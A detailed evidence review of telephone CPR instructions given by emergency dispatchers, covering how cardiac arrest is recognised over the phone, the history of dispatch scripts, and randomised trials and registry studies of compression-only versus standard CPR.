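# Emergency instructions for bystanders: the evidence from dispatch and the limits it suggests for AI assistants

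## How emergency instructions are given by telephone

Pre-arrival instructions are scripted directions that an emergency dispatcher gives a caller before the ambulance arrives. The dispatcher (some services say call handler or telecommunicator) is the trained person who answers the call and sends help. The best-known instructions are for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which means pushing rhythmically on the chest, sometimes with rescue breaths, to keep some blood moving after the heart has stopped. Others cover choking, severe bleeding and the use of naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids. The people who act on these instructions are bystanders, meaning anyone at the scene, trained or not, who is not part of the organised emergency response.

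The writer of a dispatcher's script has to decide what a frightened stranger can safely attempt with only instructions over the phone, and what the dispatcher should not say. Dispatch services have been making these decisions for about fifty years. Developers of AI assistants, which the public can consult directly, now have to make them too.

### One call about a collapsed man

Fraizer's *Fast Track To Help* describes a call from Corona, California. Carolyn Evans heard a thump downstairs and seconds later found her 64-year-old husband unconscious on the kitchen floor. She had never given CPR, and she told the dispatcher that he was turning purple and that she did not know what to do.

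The dispatcher first needs an address, to know where to send the crew. *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* (Perera, Riou and colleagues, 2025) describes the order of questions in the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), a widely used commercial set of dispatch scripts. The dispatcher asks for the address and a phone number, then whether the patient is awake and breathing. Many centres ask two medical questions, which *Dispatch-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Bobrow, Panczyk and Subido, 2012) gives as whether the victim is responsive and whether the victim is breathing normally. In cardiac arrest the heart has stopped pumping blood, and the person is unresponsive and not breathing normally. The questions cover responsiveness and breathing because those are the parts of this definition that an untrained person may be able to judge.

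If both answers are no, the dispatcher treats the patient as being in cardiac arrest, even though this has not been diagnosed. Bobrow and colleagues want dispatchers to assume that the patient needs CPR until something proves otherwise, and they set a target of one minute from picking up the call to the first compression. Speed matters because the chance of survival falls by about 7–10% with each minute without CPR, according to the US government's *CPR LifeLinks Toolkit*. In the Corona call, the dispatcher went straight from the opening questions to "Fast Track" CPR instructions and skipped the regular cardiac arrest protocol.

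Dispatchers can send an ambulance while the caller is still being coached. In Seattle in the 1970s, one dispatcher questioned the caller while another listened in and sent the crews (Fraizer, 2013, *Baby Steps*). The caller's answers determine how much help is sent. MPDS sorts calls into levels from alpha, for minor problems, to echo, for immediate threats to life (HMP Global Learning Network).

The dispatcher then follows a script. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *CPR Prearrival Script* opens by telling the caller that help is on the way and that the dispatcher will explain what to do until it arrives. The Arizona Department of Health Services' *Sample Protocols for Identifying Cardiac Arrest and Providing Telephone-Assisted CPR Instructions* begins by getting the caller and the phone next to the patient. For an adult who has suddenly collapsed, the main instruction is to push hard and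 fast in the centre of the chest, without giving rescue breaths, which is called compression-only CPR. The instructions vary with the likely cause and the patient. The Wisconsin dispatcher turns to other pages after a drowning or an overdose, or when the patient is a woman in late pregnancy, a newborn, or someone who breathes through an opening in the neck.

The dispatcher spends much of the remaining time encouraging the caller to keep going. Callers worry that they will hurt the patient, catch something, make a mistake or be sued. Bobrow and colleagues suggest a reply to each worry, such as assuring callers that they can do this and will have help throughout, or mentioning the Good Samaritan laws that protect people who step in. Once compressions have started, the dispatcher should ask whether there is an automated external defibrillator (AED) at the scene, a portable device that can shock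 the heart back into rhythm. If the patient reacts to the compressions, that is a reason to reconsider whether they are needed. The call normally ends when the crew takes over.

### Judging a patient from a stranger's words

Some centres can now add video, but in an ordinary call the dispatcher cannot see the scene. In *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2021) reviewed 32 studies of how dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest, and repeatedly noted that dispatchers depend on what the caller notices and how the caller describes it. The caller may be shouting, speaking a second language, or in a different room from the patient. Call handlers interviewed for *All sorts of colours of emotions* reported that "breathing" and "bleeding" are easily confused over the phone.

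Breathing is the hardest thing to establish, largely because of agonal breathing, a gasping reflex of the brainstem that can continue after the heart has stopped, as the brainstem's blood supply fails. Bobrow and colleagues estimate that it occurs in up to half of cardiac arrests and can last for several minutes. The gasps do little to ventilate the patient, but the caller hears a noise, sees the chest move, and reasonably reports that the patient is breathing. Callers describe snoring, gurgling, moaning, heavy breathing, or a breath every once in a while; one call-taker in *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* recalled being told that patients "sound like a fish". Gasping means that a little blood is still reaching the brain, and patients who gasp seem more likely to survive than those who do not. Gasping, the sign that most easily puts people off starting CPR, is therefore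 common among the patients CPR is most likely to save.

This is why the word "normally" matters in the second question. In the version of MPDS that Perera and colleagues studied, dispatchers ask only whether the patient is breathing and must notice any qualifications in the reply. The protocol lists phrases that should count as cardiac arrest in an unconscious patient, including "barely breathing", "gasping for air" and "making funny noises", and allows for reasonable equivalents. Callers use many descriptions that aren't on the list. Perera and colleagues listened to 375 calls in Western Australia that dispatchers had handled as cardiac arrests, and needed 23 categories to sort what callers said. Of 32 callers who said the patient was breathing, 15 also said during the opening questions that the patient was not.

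Like gasping, twitching or shaking can mislead the caller and the dispatcher. It may occur briefly in a person whose heart has just stopped, and callers who see it often report a seizure. Dispatchers may be tempted to pursue that diagnosis, and Kirby and colleagues describe how those who follow up the caller's account first are late to ask about consciousness and breathing. A fixed script is partly a defence against this, because it requires the dispatcher to ask both questions whatever the caller believes has happened.

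Experienced dispatchers also listen for gasping in the background, and some send the caller back to look at the patient again. If doubt remains, most services favour acting. The motto of the dispatch centres in King County, Washington, is "every 9-1-1 medical call is a cardiac arrest until proven otherwise".

### Where the scripts came from

The first recorded telephone instructions were improvised. In 1974 Bill Toon, a paramedic with the Phoenix Fire Department in Arizona, talked a caller through CPR on a child who had nearly drowned, and the child lived. *Not A Contest* (Fraizer, 2019) adds that a police dispatcher in Haleyville, Alabama, may have given instructions for a choking baby earlier, but that call was not recorded and its date is unknown. A medical reference article, *911, what's your emergency?*, credits Phoenix with the first organised effort to provide instructions, also in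 1974, but Toon's improvised call alone does not support that claim.

Scripts for a full range of emergencies came a few years later. In 1978 Jeff Clawson, a doctor advising the Salt Lake City Fire Department, wrote 29 protocols, each combining questions for the caller, instructions and a code for the response to send. The first working version of MPDS went into use there in September 1979. Fraizer's account appears in the journal of the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch (IAED), which Clawson founded in 1988 and which maintains MPDS, so it is not a disinterested source. The Los Angeles Times' *Fire Dept. Begins Overhaul of Medical Emergency System*, a news report from 1988, broadly supports it. It describes a card file that by then covered 32 complaints, from "abdominal pain" to "unknown problem (man down)", and notes that Clawson did not claim to have invented sorting calls by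 urgency, which Phoenix had begun.

King County built its programme around CPR. The American Heart Association's *History of CPR* dates the start to 1981, while Bobrow and colleagues date the first training of dispatchers to 1982. Either way, by the early 1980s the county's dispatchers routinely gave CPR instructions, so the service could record what happened to the patients.

MPDS has several alternatives. EMS Online's *Criteria Based Dispatch Guidelines* (2004) start with questions that every caller must be asked, then divide calls by main complaint, with criteria for what help to send and instructions for the most dangerous conditions. Alabama has a state guidebook, which only trained staff of a participating agency may use. The Los Angeles County EMS Agency publishes templates, *Dispatch Prearrival Instructions*, from which dispatch centres can develop their own scripts. Because telephone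 instructions vary between systems, a result obtained with one wording in one city may not apply in another.

### Four ways to fail

The most serious failure in a cardiac arrest call is missing the arrest, which researchers call a false negative. This can happen because the caller says the patient is breathing and the dispatcher accepts it, or because the dispatcher never asks about breathing. Nobody then starts chest compressions until the ambulance arrives.

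The opposite error is to give compressions to someone who is not in cardiac arrest. A person who has fainted, had a seizure or drunk too much can be unresponsive and breathing oddly, and so may be mistaken for someone in arrest. A patient given an instruction for a condition he or she does not have is a false positive. A centre that stopped asking about breathing and relied on unconsciousness alone would miss fewer arrests and start compressions sooner, but bystanders would also give compressions to many more false positives. How far a service should go in that direction depends on how much harm unneeded compressions do.

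A bystander given the right instruction for the right patient may still carry it out badly. They may put their hands in the wrong place, compress the chest too shallowly, or be unable to move a heavy patient off a soft bed. Laerdal's *T-CPR Quality Improvement Toolkit* (2024) lists repositioning the patient and explaining the technique among the particular difficulties of teaching CPR by phone. The dispatcher cannot see the bystander's hands, and a caller who says "yes, I'm doing it" may not be following the instruction.

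Finally, even a correct instruction, performed well, can delay or interrupt more useful care. Every sentence added to a script takes time. Rescue breaths, for example, take longer to explain than compressions, and the patient's blood does not circulate during the explanation. A lone bystander who goes to look for a defibrillator has to stop compressions. The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), which reviews the evidence on which national guidelines draw, says that if no defibrillator is at hand, dispatchers should offer directions for fetching one when there is more than one rescuer.

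### What each kind of study can show

In a randomised trial, chance decides which of two instructions a caller receives. With enough patients, the two groups will be alike in everything else, so a difference in survival larger than luck would explain must come from the instruction. Researchers normally count each patient in the group that chance assigned, even if the bystander gave up or did something different. The result therefore combines any benefit of the instruction with the effects of poor technique and lost time. Someone choosing between two scripts wants to know this combined effect, but it does not show how much each part contributed.

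Trials have limits, however. A trial of CPR instructions enrols only patients whom the dispatcher has already judged to be in arrest, so it provides no evidence about those the dispatcher missed. Trials compare one instruction with another because it would now be unethical to assign callers at random to receive no help. Some questions have not been tested in trials at all. The American Red Cross' *Dispatcher/Telecommunicator-Assisted CPR* guideline notes that no trial has compared different ways of finding out whether a patient is breathing normally.

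Researchers need registries to study missed arrests. A cardiac arrest registry records every arrest that ambulance crews attend in an area, and researchers can use call recordings to see which ones the dispatcher recognised. Registries show how instructions perform in ordinary service, on a far larger scale than any trial, but they make it harder to tell whether the instructions caused an outcome. Bystanders who follow instructions may differ from those who refuse, and so may their patients. Before-and-after studies, which compare survival in the years on either side of a new programme, have a related weakness, since ambulances and hospitals change over the same years. If gasping patients are both harder to recognise as being in arrest and more likely to live, a simple comparison of recognised and missed arrests will understate how useful the instructions are.

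Which errors a study can count also depends on which patients it leaves out. A registry of confirmed arrests contains no false positives. Perera and colleagues studied calls that dispatchers had treated as arrests. They could measure how often the dispatchers were right but not how many arrests the dispatchers had missed, and they acknowledge this limit. Only a study of all unconscious patients can count both errors. Someone must also listen to the recordings and decide what happened, which CARES, an American registry, warns can take careful judgement.

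Simulations are well suited to studying bad technique. Volunteers work on a manikin or a dummy limb while someone reads them a script, and instruments record how deep they press, where they put their hands, or how long they take. Researchers can change one phrase while keeping everything else the same, and can repeat the test with as many volunteers as they can find. But simulations cannot measure survival because there is no patient, and volunteers in a quiet room who know that nobody is dying probably perform better than they would in a real emergency.

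Expert protocols, meaning dispatch scripts and the guidelines behind them, record what specialists judged sensible after looking at whatever studies existed. They show what dispatchers may tell callers and why, and they sometimes identify a risk that no study has measured, but they don't independently confirm that an instruction works. Two protocols may agree only because they drew on the same committee.

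### Certainty of evidence

Guideline writers grade the certainty of evidence as very low, low, moderate or high, according to how far one can trust the estimated effect. ILCOR uses the GRADE system, in which evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers lower the grade if the studies were poorly run, had inconsistent results, were too small, or did not directly test the question at hand. *Basic Life Support* (Bray, Smyth and colleagues, 2025), the latest ILCOR review, marked down some studies of bystander CPR for the last of these reasons, because they compared compressions alone with 15 compressions to every 2 breaths, a ratio no longer in use.

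Kirby and colleagues use "certainty" differently from GRADE. They rate each paper as high, moderate or low certainty according to how well the study was done for its type, and they rate an interview study of ten dispatch staff as high. A GRADE rating applies to a body of evidence about one effect.

The certainty of the evidence does not by itself determine how strongly something is recommended. The American Heart Association's *Part 4* (2025) grades each recommendation separately for its strength and for its evidence, which ranges from high-quality randomised trials to expert opinion. Where there is very little or no direct evidence, ILCOR may issue a "good practice statement", which is labelled as the opinion of its experts. Bray and colleagues report that ILCOR strongly recommends that dispatch centres use a standard method to recognise cardiac arrest, and that dispatchers give callers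 CPR instructions when an adult's heart has stopped, although it grades the certainty of the evidence for both as very low. A committee can defend that position if doing nothing is nearly always fatal and the instruction seldom does much harm. The argument depends heavily on the second condition, which would have to be established separately for an instruction in any other emergency.

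## Randomised trials of chest compressions with and without rescue breaths

Standard CPR alternates chest compressions with rescue breaths, which a bystander usually gives mouth to mouth. Four trials randomly assigned real callers to receive dispatcher instructions for both or for compressions alone. None found a clear difference in survival. Many dispatch services nevertheless dropped the breaths for adult patients, largely because giving them takes a caller time and effort.

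### Four trials on live emergency calls

*Cardiopulmonary resuscitation by chest compression alone or with mouth-to-mouth ventilation* (Hallstrom, Cobb and colleagues, 2000) reports the first trial, which took place in Seattle. Despite years of public training there, bystanders gave no CPR in almost half of witnessed arrests. A dispatcher could need 2.4 minutes to explain compressions and breaths together. Leaving out the breaths saved 1.4 minutes, and dispatchers gave the complete instructions in 81% of compression-only cases, compared with 62% of the others. In the compression-only group, 14.6% of patients left hospital alive, compared with 10.4% in the other group. But with only 520 patients, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 18 times in 100 if the two instructions worked equally well.

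The Dispatcher-Assisted Resuscitation Trial (DART), reported in *CPR with Chest Compression Alone or with Rescue Breathing* (Rea, Fahrenbruch and colleagues, 2010), was nearly four times as large. It ran in London and in King and Thurston counties in Washington State. Once a dispatcher suspected cardiac arrest and the caller agreed to help, the dispatcher opened a sealed envelope containing one of two scripts. One script had instructions for 50 compressions in a row. The other had instructions for two breaths and then 15 compressions, repeated in that ratio. Dispatchers tried to exclude patients under 18 and cases of injury, drowning, choking or strangulation.

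Dispatchers opened 5,525 envelopes, but the analysis included only 1,941 patients. Ambulance crews found that nearly 2,000 of the others were not in cardiac arrest and more than 1,000 showed signs of irreversible death. Similar numbers were excluded from each group. The researchers determined from call recordings that 80.5% of callers in the compression-only group gave compressions, compared with 72.7% in the group with breaths.

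Svensson and colleagues ran the third trial through 18 Swedish dispatch centres between 2005 and 2009. According to Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2018), an appraisal of the trial, the researchers included only witnessed collapses and excluded trauma, blocked airways, drowning, intoxication, children under eight, and callers who already knew standard CPR. Of 3,809 randomised cases, 1,276 remained for analysis, and 11.7% of the patients analysed did not get the type of CPR they were assigned. The researchers had planned for 2,213 patients in each group, but cut the target to 1,000 per group after CPR guidelines changed and practical difficulties arose, and finished with about 640.

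The most recent trial is a pilot for a larger one called TANGO2. Riva, Boberg and colleagues (2024), in *Compression-Only or Standard Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation for Trained Laypersons in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, enrolled only cases where a bystander had previous CPR training, and excluded trauma, pregnancy, intoxication and anyone under 18. For standard CPR, dispatchers used the current ratio of 30 compressions to 2 breaths. Swedish centres screened 11,838 calls and randomised 2,168, of which 1,250 were arrests that crews treated. In the compression-only group 16.3% switched to standard CPR, and 18.5% of the standard group switched to compressions only. This much crossover makes the two groups' results more alike, so their almost identical survival is weaker evidence that the two methods work equally well.

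| Trial | Patients (compressions only / with breaths) | Survival measured at | Compressions only | With breaths | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 2000 | 241 / 279 | Hospital discharge | 14.6% | 10.4% | 4.2 (−1.5 to 9.8) |
| DART, 2010 | 981 / 960 | Hospital discharge | 12.5% | 11.0% | 1.5 (−1.4 to 4.4) |
| Sweden, 2010 | 620 / 656 | 30 days | 8.7% | 7.0% | 1.7 (−1.2 to 4.6) |
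| TANGO2 pilot, 2024 | 640 / 610 | 1 day | 28.6% | 28.4% | 0.2 (about −4.8 to 5.2, calculated from the published rates) |

A confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. All four intervals include zero, so no single trial shows that either instruction saves more lives. All four estimates favour compressions alone, although the last is almost zero.

Compressions without breaths might keep the heart going but deprive the brain of oxygen, so that more patients survive with severe disability. DART checked for this at two of its three sites and found no sign of it. In the compression-only group, 14.4% of patients left hospital with good or moderately impaired brain function, compared with 11.5% in the other group. The first Swedish trial did not assess brain function.

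Pooling the trials gives a slightly firmer answer. In *Compression-only or standard cardiopulmonary resuscitation for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, Sandhu, Maan and colleagues (2025) combined the three that followed patients beyond the first day. They estimated that patients were 1.22 times as likely to survive with compressions alone as with standard resuscitation, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.46. An earlier review by Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, found almost the same ratio, 1.21, according to *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about cardiac arrest management?*. The 2025 interval only just excludes "no difference", and a few more or fewer deaths would change that. Sandhu and colleagues also wrongly state that callers in the Seattle trial and the first Swedish trial received no instructions. The pooled figure is a reason to think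 that compressions alone are no worse, but it is weak evidence that they are better.

### What the breaths cost

When an adult's heart stops suddenly, the blood still holds some oxygen, and the immediate problem is that it is not moving. Compressions move it, but it stops again each time a bystander pauses to give breaths. ILCOR's *BLS 2112 DA CCO vs conventional CPR EtD*, the table in which its experts recorded their judgements, cites links between these interruptions and reduced blood flow to the heart, and poorer survival in animals. The pauses can be long enough to halve the number of compressions. Sandhu and colleagues cite about 88 compressions a minute in the first several minutes with compressions alone, and 44 with breaths.

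Breaths are also hard to teach by phone, because the caller has to open the airway, make a seal over the patient's mouth and blow hard enough to raise the chest. Rea and colleagues suggest that bystanders' breaths may have no physiological effect, in which case DART compared continuous compressions with interrupted ones. When they looked only at cases where the bystander had started compressions, the gap in favour of compressions alone was usually wider, which they took as a hint that the advantage was physiological. That comparison is weaker than the main one because more callers had dropped out of one group than the other, so those who remained may have differed.

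In the DART recordings, 46 of the 960 cases in the group with breaths ended with the caller hearing the breathing instruction and not acting on it. In another 49, the caller gave breaths but never started compressions. Almost one in ten therefore stopped at the breaths, partly because the script put them first. The TANGO2 wording, which appears in BiotechHunter's *Compression Only CPR Versus Standard CPR in Out-Of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, asks for 30 compressions before the first breath, so a caller who balks at mouth-to-mouth has at least started compressions. DART probably overstates the harm of including breaths in a script that follows that order.

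Callers' reluctance to give rescue breaths is understandable. NEJM Clinician mentions fear of incompetence and of infection, and bystanders may be especially unwilling to put their mouth to a stranger's. But *Intentional interruptions during compression only CPR* (Catalisano, Milazzo and colleagues, 2024) notes that CPR quality falls quickly when compressions are continuous. Someone who stops to give two breaths also gets a short rest.

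### Observational studies that point the other way

The results of larger, non-randomised studies conflict with those of the trials and with one another. Cash, Nehme and colleagues (2024) reviewed six of these studies for ILCOR in *Dispatcher-assisted Compression-only CPR compared with Conventional CPR in Adults*. The results below are odds ratios, adjusted for known differences between patients, and a figure under 1 means survival was less likely with compressions alone.

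Two studies of Japanese national records reached opposite results. Kitamura and colleagues (2018) studied 143,500 arrests and found slightly better 30-day survival with compressions alone (ratio 1.05, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.10). Goto, Funada and colleagues (2021), in *Dispatcher instructions for bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation and neurologically intact survival*, studied 24,947 witnessed arrests and found worse survival with compressions alone (0.72, 0.59 to 0.88). Wnent and colleagues (2021) found a similar result to Goto's in 5,406 European cases (0.69, 0.53 to 0.90). TCTMD's *Hands-Only CPR for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Gaining Traction, With Good Results* reports that a Swedish registry study also found an odds ratio of 1.2 in favour of standard CPR.

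A bystander who gives breaths has probably taken a course, and may also push harder and start sooner. In registry data, the benefits of that training then appear to come from the breaths. Bias can also run in the opposite direction. Bystanders may be more inclined to give breaths after a choking or an overdose, and in DART, patients whose arrest had a non-cardiac cause survived less often whichever instruction the caller heard. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded factors. Cash and colleagues judged all six studies to be at critical risk of bias and declined to pool them.

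Goto's result and DART's could both be right, because they concern different ratios of compressions to breaths. If compressions alone reduced the odds of survival as much as Goto and colleagues estimate, DART's 11.0% survival with breaths would have fallen to about 8% without them, a loss of almost three percentage points. DART's confidence interval excludes a loss of more than 1.4 points. But Goto and colleagues compared compressions alone with the 30:2 ratio, which interrupts compressions half as often as DART's 15:2, so breaths might do better at 30:2. The only dispatcher trial to have tested 30:2 is the Swedish pilot, which had heavy crossover and only one day of follow-up. The trials therefore deserve more weight than the registries for the older 15:2 ratio, but the question is more open for the current 30:2 ratio than the trials alone suggest.

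*Similar Cardiac and Neurological Outcomes of Chest Compression-Only Versus Standard CPR*, a preprint, pools 18 studies and 232,655 cases and finds no significant difference in survival to discharge or in brain function. The size of the sample does not settle the question, because 13 of the studies are observational and most of the cases therefore carry the biases just described. After removal of an outlier, the preprint's abstract reports higher one-month mortality with standard CPR, with an odds ratio of 1.32. A summary for clinicians, HCN's *Bystander sCPR and Chest Compression-Only CPR Yield Similar Outcomes in OHCA*, assigns the same odds ratio to compressions alone, so neither version is a safe basis for choosing an instruction.

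### Why "no difference" was enough

A finding of no difference usually gives a service no reason to change its instructions, but it can justify switching to compressions alone, because that instruction was shorter and easier and more callers acted on it. Compressions alone only had to be not much worse than compressions with rescue breaths. The lower ends of the confidence intervals show how much worse they could plausibly be, which in the three trials with longer follow-up was 1.5, 1.4 and 1.2 patients in every 100.

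In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept in exchange for a simpler treatment. Washington University Emergency Medicine suggests that Svensson's team might have considered this design. All three trials were designed to find a difference instead, so readers have to choose the margin themselves. If only 11 patients in 100 survive, a loss of 1.4 in 100 would be about one survivor in eight. The trials showed that a large loss is unlikely and a gain somewhat more likely than not, but they did not prove the two instructions equal.

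The trials' survival figures already include any benefit from a faster explanation and from more callers reaching compressions, so counting these advantages of the simpler script again would be a mistake. It is also unsurprising that the extra compressions had so little visible effect on survival. If compressions raised a patient's chance of survival from 6% to 12%, getting eight more callers in every 100 to give them would save about one more patient in 200, and a trial of DART's size could not detect that. Rea and colleagues estimated that they would have needed about 4,200 patients to confirm even the larger difference they saw in survival with good brain function.

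The trials could hardly measure whether compression-only instructions make bystanders more willing to help. DART dispatchers opened the randomisation envelope only after the caller had agreed to help, and the first Swedish trial excluded callers who refused. If people are more willing to help when nobody asks them to give mouth-to-mouth, the trials missed most of that benefit. ILCOR's experts gave weight to this possibility. They cited places where bystander CPR became more common after dispatchers switched to compressions alone or emphasised them more, though such before-and-after comparisons are only suggestive.

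ILCOR rated both the benefits and the harms of omitting rescue breaths as small, and concluded that the balance "probably favors" omitting them. It strongly recommends compression-only instructions for adults, based on low-certainty evidence.

### Patients and places the trials left out

The case for compressions alone depends on the blood still containing oxygen. In drowning or choking, the heart stops because of a lack of oxygen, so circulating the same blood accomplishes less. DART excluded most such patients but included some arrests from lung disease and overdose. Among patients with non-cardiac causes, 5.0% survived with compressions alone and 7.2% with breaths added. Among those with cardiac causes, 15.5% survived with compressions alone and 12.3% with breaths added. Neither difference was statistically significant, and comparing enough subgroups will produce some contrasts by chance.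 However, this contrast is consistent with the animal experiments and with two observational studies of respiratory disease and drowning in *The outcome of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest based on the etiology*.

Rea and colleagues calculated that if the subgroup results were real and dispatchers always knew the cause, matching the instruction to the cause would let 156 patients in 1,000 survive with favourable brain function. The figure would be 144 with compressions alone for everyone, and 115 with compressions and rescue breaths for everyone. Giving everyone compressions alone would therefore achieve most of the possible gain, and knowing the cause would add 12 patients in 1,000. The real addition would be smaller, since dispatchers would sometimes guess the cause wrong. But callers can usually tell a dispatcher about a drowning, so a separate script for drowning is practical.

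These trials included few children. Lack of oxygen causes a larger share of cardiac arrests in children than in adults, so results from adults in their sixties are a poor guide to what a parent should do for a child.

The trials also took place where help came quickly. *Push hard, push fast, if you're downtown*, a critique of the evidence behind American and European guidelines, gives the average response time in the Seattle trial as four minutes. It was 6.5 minutes in DART and ten in the first Swedish trial. Breaths may matter more when help takes longer, because the body uses up more of its oxygen. In witnessed DART cases where a crew arrived within six minutes, 29.1% of patients survived with compressions alone and 21.3% with breaths added. Where the crew took longer, the figures were 13.6% and 14.2%. The Swedish researchers looked for a similar pattern but found none. The trials offer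 very little guidance for a caller on a remote farm who will be alone for half an hour.

The full TANGO2 trial should answer some of this. It uses the 30:2 ratio, measures survival at 30 days, and has the non-inferiority design that the earlier trials lacked. It has not yet reported results. TrialX's *Compression Only CPR Versus Standard CPR in Out-Of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* lists it as still recruiting in May 2026, with centres in northern Italy added to the Swedish ones in 2025. BiotechHunter gives a target of 3,260 patients and a primary completion date of December 2027. But the trial excludes cases in which no bystander has had CPR training. Even if its result is clear, the evidence for untrained callers, who most need a script, will still come from trials that used the old ratio.

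None of the four trials had a comparison group without dispatcher instructions, so they cannot show how many patients survived because of the instructions.

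## Registry and before-and-after studies of survival

To find out whether CPR instructions save lives, researchers have to rely on registries and on before-and-after studies of communities that introduced a programme. Most of this evidence suggests a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

Researchers have made three comparisons. Some studies compare patients who received CPR on a dispatcher's instructions with patients who received none before the ambulance came. Some compare instructed CPR with CPR that a bystander started unprompted. Others compare a whole community before and after its dispatchers began a programme, so they include patients whose callers heard the instructions but did not act on them.

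### Instructed CPR compared with no CPR

In a large early study from King County, Washington, Rea and colleagues (2001) reported on 7,265 adults whose hearts had stopped from a cardiac cause between 1983 and 2000. Eberhard, Linderoth and colleagues included it among the 14 observational studies they reviewed in *Impact of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation on neurologically intact survival* (2021). The table gives the King County results with those of three later studies of adults, including Wu and colleagues' Arizona registry study, *Telephone cardiopulmonary resuscitation is independently associated with improved survival* (2018). The percentages are for survival to hospital discharge, except in Japan, where they are for survival at one month. The odds ratios compare each kind of CPR with no CPR, adjusted for known differences between patients.

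| Study | Patients | No CPR | Instructed CPR | Spontaneous CPR | Odds ratio, instructed (95% confidence interval) | Odds ratio, spontaneous (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King County, 1983–2000 | 7,265 | 11.3% | 15.2% | 21.4% | 1.45 (1.21–1.73) | 1.69 (1.42–2.01) |
| Arizona, 2011–2014 | 2,310 | 8.6% | 12.3% | 15.5% | 1.64 (1.16–2.30) | 1.51 (1.04–2.18) |
| South Korea, 2012–2015 | 53,240 | 4.7% | 7.1% | 9.0% | Urban 1.10 (1.01–1.20); rural 2.15 (1.35–3.43) | Urban 1.15 (1.02–1.30); rural 1.75 (1.01–3.04) |
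| Japan, 2010–2016 | 582,483 | 5.0% | 5.6% | 8.7% | 1.24 (1.19–1.28) | 1.76 (1.69–1.82) |

Every adjusted estimate of survival favours instructed CPR over none. So does every adjusted estimate of survival with good brain function, which five of the reviewed studies reported, two of them in children. But the estimates vary considerably in size. Applied to the survival rates without CPR, they imply from less than one to about five extra survivors for every 100 patients who receive instructed CPR.

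Some of the spread in the estimates may come from differences in what the researchers adjusted for. The Korean and Japanese researchers adjusted for whether the heart was, when the crew arrived, in a rhythm that a defibrillator could shock, and the King County and Arizona researchers did not. CPR may help keep the heart in such a rhythm. If so, adjusting for the rhythm removes part of the benefit the researchers were trying to measure, and the lower estimates would be too low.

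The group without telephone instruction also included cases in which instruction had been given but had failed. In 32% of the Japanese cases counted as "no CPR", a dispatcher had given instructions and the bystander had not carried them out.

University of Southern Denmark's *Hurtig indsats fra personer på stedet spiller afgørende rolle ved hjertestop* describes the newest large registry study, a 2026 analysis of 21,413 Danish patients. The researchers compared survival according to whether the first CPR came from a bystander already present, a volunteer or other first responder, or the ambulance crew. They did not separate instructed from spontaneous CPR, so the study cannot replace the older estimates of the effect of instructions.

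### Who ends up receiving CPR

*Performance review of regional emergency medical service pre‐arrival cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Fukushima, Kawai and colleagues, 2017) recorded what happened between the call and the first compression in three Japanese fire districts. Dispatchers recognised 481 arrests in which nobody had yet started CPR. They could not give instructions in 113 of these, including 31 where the caller refused, 15 where the caller was too distressed, 13 where the caller could not move the patient to a hard, flat surface, and 16 where the body was already stiff. They gave instructions in the other 368, and 162 of those callers began compressions during the call.

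A patient whose body has stiffened was beyond help before anyone called. If researchers leave such patients in the group without CPR, that group will have poor survival whatever effect CPR has. Patients whom relatives found after an unknown delay, or whose frail spouses could not move them off the bed, also lower the group's survival, though less strongly.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose CPR has no effect on survival, and dispatchers instruct 200 callers to give it. Half of the callers saw the collapse and are kneeling beside the patient, and 14% of their patients will survive. The other half found the patient late or cannot reach him properly, and 4% of their patients will survive. If 80 callers in the first group and 20 in the second follow the instructions, about 12 of the 100 patients who receive CPR will survive (11.2 from the first group and 0.8 from the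 second). About 6 of the 100 who don't receive it will survive (2.8 and 3.2), so following the instructions will appear to double survival even though it has no effect.

Researchers can correct for this if they know which callers saw the collapse, and most of the studies in the table did so. They seldom know how capable the caller was or, when nobody saw the collapse, how long the patient had been lying there.

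One way around this problem is to compare patients by whether the dispatcher offered instructions, regardless of what the caller then did. Goto and colleagues' 2014 study of Japanese children, also included in Eberhard's review, reports the numbers needed for this comparison. In the usual comparison, 11.5% of children who received instructed CPR were alive after a month, against 8.4% of those who received no CPR. When the children are grouped by offer instead, 10.3% of the 2,698 whose callers were offered instructions survived, against 9.0% of the 1,608 who received neither an offer nor CPR. The gap shrinks from about three percentage points to just over one, which could be chance. For survival with good brain function, it almost disappears (3.1% against 3.0%). A footnote in the review describes the 2,698 as children who received no CPR, but the counts add up only if they include every child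 whose caller was offered instructions.

The children whose callers were offered instructions but gave no CPR had the lowest survival rate, at 6.9% (47 of 679), lower even than the children whose callers were offered no instructions. Whatever stopped the callers from acting was probably also a bad sign for the child. Hearing instructions is unlikely to have harmed these children.

Comparing patients by whether the dispatcher offered instructions has its own weakness, because the arrests that dispatchers miss may include more gasping patients, who have better chances of survival. A small Helsinki study of witnessed arrests with a shockable rhythm had a more favourable result. Survival was 43.1% among the 123 patients for whom the dispatcher offered instructions and 32.3% among the 223 for whom the dispatcher did not, even though bystanders had started CPR on their own for some of the 223.

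A late ambulance creates a bias in the opposite direction. A longer wait gives the dispatcher more time to get compressions started but makes the patient less likely to live. Suppose this time that CPR adds four survivors per 100, raising survival from 20% to 24% when the ambulance comes quickly and from 4% to 8% when it is late. Bystanders start CPR for 25 of 100 patients with a quick ambulance and 75 of 100 with a late one. Of the 100 patients who received CPR, 12 survive, compared with 16 of the 100 who did not, so CPR looks harmful overall even though it improved survival in both situations.

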